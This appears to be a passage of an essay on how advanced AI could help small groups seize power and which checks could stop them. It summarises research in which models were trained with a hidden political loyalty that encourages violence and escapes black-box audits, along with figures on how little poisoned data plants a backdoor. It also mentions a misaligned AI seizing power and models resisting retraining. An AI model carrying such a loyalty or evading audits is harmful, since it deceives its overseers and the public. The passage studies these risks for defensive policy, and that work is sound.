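The Soviet coup of August 1991 illustrates the second step. Hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the coup collapsed within three days. An elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, whereas robots trained to obey the hardliners would have stormed it.

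Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could help plotters. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its systems and wait for the army to buy them. Or a few people in a company or government could have exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion. Someone who can run a million copies of such a system can get more work done than most ministries, without employees who might leak the plan to the press.

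The first two ways depend on machines that armies do not yet have in large numbers. Exclusive access instead requires a lead over other developers, and the top developers are only months apart. This small gap gives some protection, but that protection would disappear if AI sped up research so much that rivals a few months behind had nothing comparable.

A plotter would also have to trust his AI, because a misaligned system could take power for itself if there were no human followers to watch it. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would expose everyone else to a possible takeover by the AI as well as by him.

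Davidson and colleagues want developers to write and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable systems with several institutions. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's robots had a secret loyalty, an army that bought from three suppliers could still use the other two fleets. These measures have to come early, because people who already had a superintelligent AI could block any rule meant to restrain them.

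### Searching a model for a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether audits can find secret loyalties. They trained three small open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion weights, to favour one real politician, then tried to detect the loyalty. If a user expressed extreme views and was considering violence or sabotage that would help this politician, the models were meant to encourage it. Otherwise they were meant to behave like ordinary assistants.

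The training worked. The models encouraged the user in about 70% of the conversations where they were meant to, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the cue and at most 1% of conversations where a different politician would have benefited.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by talking to them, without looking at their weights or training data. Their methods included asking directly about loyalties, beginning the model's answer for it, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. None of the methods found the loyalty when the auditor knew only that a model might have one, or knew what triggered it but not whom it served. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model and in fewer on the others. An automated auditor that invents its own test conversations also could not reliably tell the loyal models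 from ordinary ones.

Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model read 100 randomly chosen training conversations and rated how worrying each was. Its highest ratings identified planted examples even when these were only about 3% of the data. A random sample of 100 would miss such examples about 4% of the time. The check became less precise as the planted share fell, and a real plotter could use a much smaller share. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If those 250 were hidden among ten million documents, a random sample of 100 would have a 0.25% chance of including any of them, so auditors would need to screen all the documents.

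The models were small and their loyalty was narrow. A superintelligence loyal to one person in every situation would have more occasions to reveal that loyalty, but would also be much better at hiding it. Either way, auditors need the complete training data, and the head of the project may decide what they see.

### Watching everyone

Containment can also concentrate power over people who never use the AI. If anyone could get an equally capable model, governments might try to watch everybody who could misuse it. Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes the surveillance this might require. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. The software blurs intimate images and can hide people's identities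 until they are needed for an investigation. Other people and programs monitor the officers.

Bostrom offers this as an illustration of what it might take to make a vulnerable world safe, not as a policy for today, and he accepts that a despotic government could abuse it. Such a government would need almost no new equipment, because software that recognises someone growing a virus could also recognise someone organising a strike if the government changed its list of suspicious activities.

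Surveillance used to need many people, which gave it the same weakness as a coup. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and it still relied on informers. AI could do most of that work. A ruler who could hear every conversation could stop every conspiracy against him, so a surveillance state might last much longer than earlier tyrannies.

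The case for surveillance is still serious. If one person in a billion both could and would destroy a city each year, the world would lose about eight cities a year, and most people would probably agree to wear the tag. But nobody has shown that such a weapon will exist, and governments have often abused far weaker surveillance. Monitoring DNA orders and large data centres would stop fewer attackers but be much less useful to a tyrant, so it is the better place to start.

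### An executive orders a break-in

A chief executive learns that reporters are investigating him. He orders his staff to have the flaw-finding model break into their phones.

If the order needs several people's approval, the boss has to find accomplices. Suppose three employees must approve and each has a 20% chance of agreeing. The chance that the first three all agree is 0.8%, but if he can replace anyone who refuses, he will fill all three places after asking about 15 people on average. The rule therefore delays a determined boss and leaves about 12 witnesses who refused, unless he can make AI agents the approvers. OpenAI already requires several people to approve changes to critical systems, but a rule that bound the chief executive would also have to stop him from choosing the approvers.

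Records that nobody can secretly alter would preserve evidence of the order. Each entry in such a log contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing one entry changes every fingerprint that follows. If an outsider holds a copy of the latest fingerprint, even the person who runs the log can't rewrite it unnoticed. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to detect false website certificates, but using them to record how companies use their own frontier models is still mostly a proposal. A log can't prevent the break-in, and it won't record anything the executive does with the model on a machine without logging.

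The model itself might refuse to help. Developers already train their public models to turn down many hacking requests, and such a model could refuse the executive as it would a criminal. This is safer than letting a model resist retraining, because a model that only refuses requests leaves its engineers in control. But companies keep versions with fewer safeguards for testing, as OpenAI did in July, and the executive could ask for one of those. Refusal restrains him only if he lacks the authority to get another version or have this one retrained.

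A government can get around an AI company's refusal by changing suppliers. In March 2026, Anthropic tried to limit the US military's use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The White House rejected any limits and banned the military from using Claude. Anthropic kept its principles, but that does not stop a government from buying AI from another company.

The 12 employees who refused the executive could go to the police or the press. Breaking into phones is a crime, so ordinary whistleblower law might protect them. They would be less safe if he had ordered something that no law clearly forbids, such as training a model to be loyal to him. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out that ordinary laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers are not illegal yet.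 They describe how Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024, by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. California law now protects some employees who report serious dangers, but the federal protections they discuss are only proposals.

A dispute at OpenAI in October shows how hard it can be to judge such cases from outside. The company dismissed three safety researchers who had been involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers said their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise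 concerns. Both claims could be true, since an employee who finds something alarming usually has to handle sensitive information to report it.

### Outside assessors

An assessor from another organisation does not depend on the executive for their career. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), notes that nuclear power and banking already have on-site inspections.

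The first such assessment of a frontier developer took place in March 2026, when one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The second was METR and Redwood Research's six-day investigation at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues point out that those investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

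In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its access.

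Those limits are considerable. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the staff's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

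Under a rule like that, an engineer could not report the break-in confidentially. The assessors might still come across it, although their job is to look for misbehavior by models, not executives. If the break-in took 50 sessions with the model and the assessors read a random 2% of all sessions, they would have a 64% chance of reading at least one of the 50. They would have no chance if the executive could keep those sessions out of the sample.

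Charnock and colleagues recommend permanent assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information from a report but not unfavourable findings. Serious concerns that the company failed to address would go to its board, and eventually to a government body, so a chief executive could not simply ignore them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, adds that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and that their pay must not depend on what they find.

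The assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, so either company could end them. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year, but the audit checks only whether they comply with that law.

### When the order comes from a president

A court could imprison an executive who misused the AI. If a president ordered the misuse, the prosecutors would work for him, and in the United States he could pardon anyone they convicted of a federal crime. Judges could still block the order, and Congress could demand documents, cut off money or impeach him, but these measures are slow and depend on somebody finding out. The government's own work on AI is hard to follow. Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, reported in July that companies and policy groups were worried about how little the government was telling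 them.

New federal laws have also been slow to come. Bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill, which he promised to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

If a whole government is misusing a superintelligence, the check has to come from abroad. Countries could share control of the AI by encrypting its weights and dividing up the key. One way is to make the key the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and give each of five countries a different point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three countries can work out the key together. Two points fit infinitely many parabolas, and in the version that engineers use, which replaces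 ordinary numbers with a finite set, they reveal nothing about the key.

A president who wanted the superintelligence to break into reporters' phones would then need help from two foreign governments. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run them, so the country that hosts the machines could copy the weights the first time its partners agreed to a legitimate use. The partners would want inspectors there to prevent this, but the host's army could throw them out. No country currently shares control of a frontier model in this way.

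### Few holders or many?

A society could give everyone else the same capability as the people in control, instead of watching those people. If reporters, the opposition and the courts all had a model as good as the executive's, they could fix security flaws in their phones before the executive used them to break in, and check government software for hidden loyalties. This would work even if every approver was corrupt and no assessor noticed anything. If the model was open-weight, no ruler could take it back.

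If superintelligent AI is widely distributed, people can use their own AI to counter some of the harms others cause with an equal one, but not all of them. It might expose a plot in time, but it can't bring back people who have died in an epidemic. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and wide distribution lets millions of people try. Wide distribution is also irreversible, whereas a government that starts by giving access to a few people can always admit more.

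Ngo observes that people who worry most about small groups tend to fear decentralised AI, while those who worry about large institutions fear centralisation. He suspects that the first worry is more common among US Democrats and the second among Republicans, and he does not want AI safety to split along party lines.

The two risks change at different rates as the number of holders grows. Suppose that each institution with a superintelligence has a 5% chance a year of trying to seize power, and that an attempt succeeds only if at least half of the holders take part. Each also has a 1% chance a year of letting somebody cause a catastrophe, through carelessness or a leak. If all these events are independent, the yearly risks are:

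| Number of holders | Seizure of power | Catastrophic misuse | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 101 | almost 0 | 64% | 64% |

The figures are invented, but they show why a few holders may be safer than one or many. Going from one holder to three removes most of the risk of a seizure of power, because a plotter now needs an accomplice. Beyond three, little of that risk remains, and each new holder adds to the risk of catastrophe. Even if the chance of catastrophe per holder were a hundred times smaller, the best number would rise only from three to seven.

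This favours the proposal by Davidson and colleagues to share the best systems among several institutions, over both a single guarded project and open release. But the institutions have to be roughly equal, or the strongest can ignore the rest. They also have to be independent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could check one another's executives, but all three are American companies, and in June the US government made one of them withdraw its best models with a single letter.
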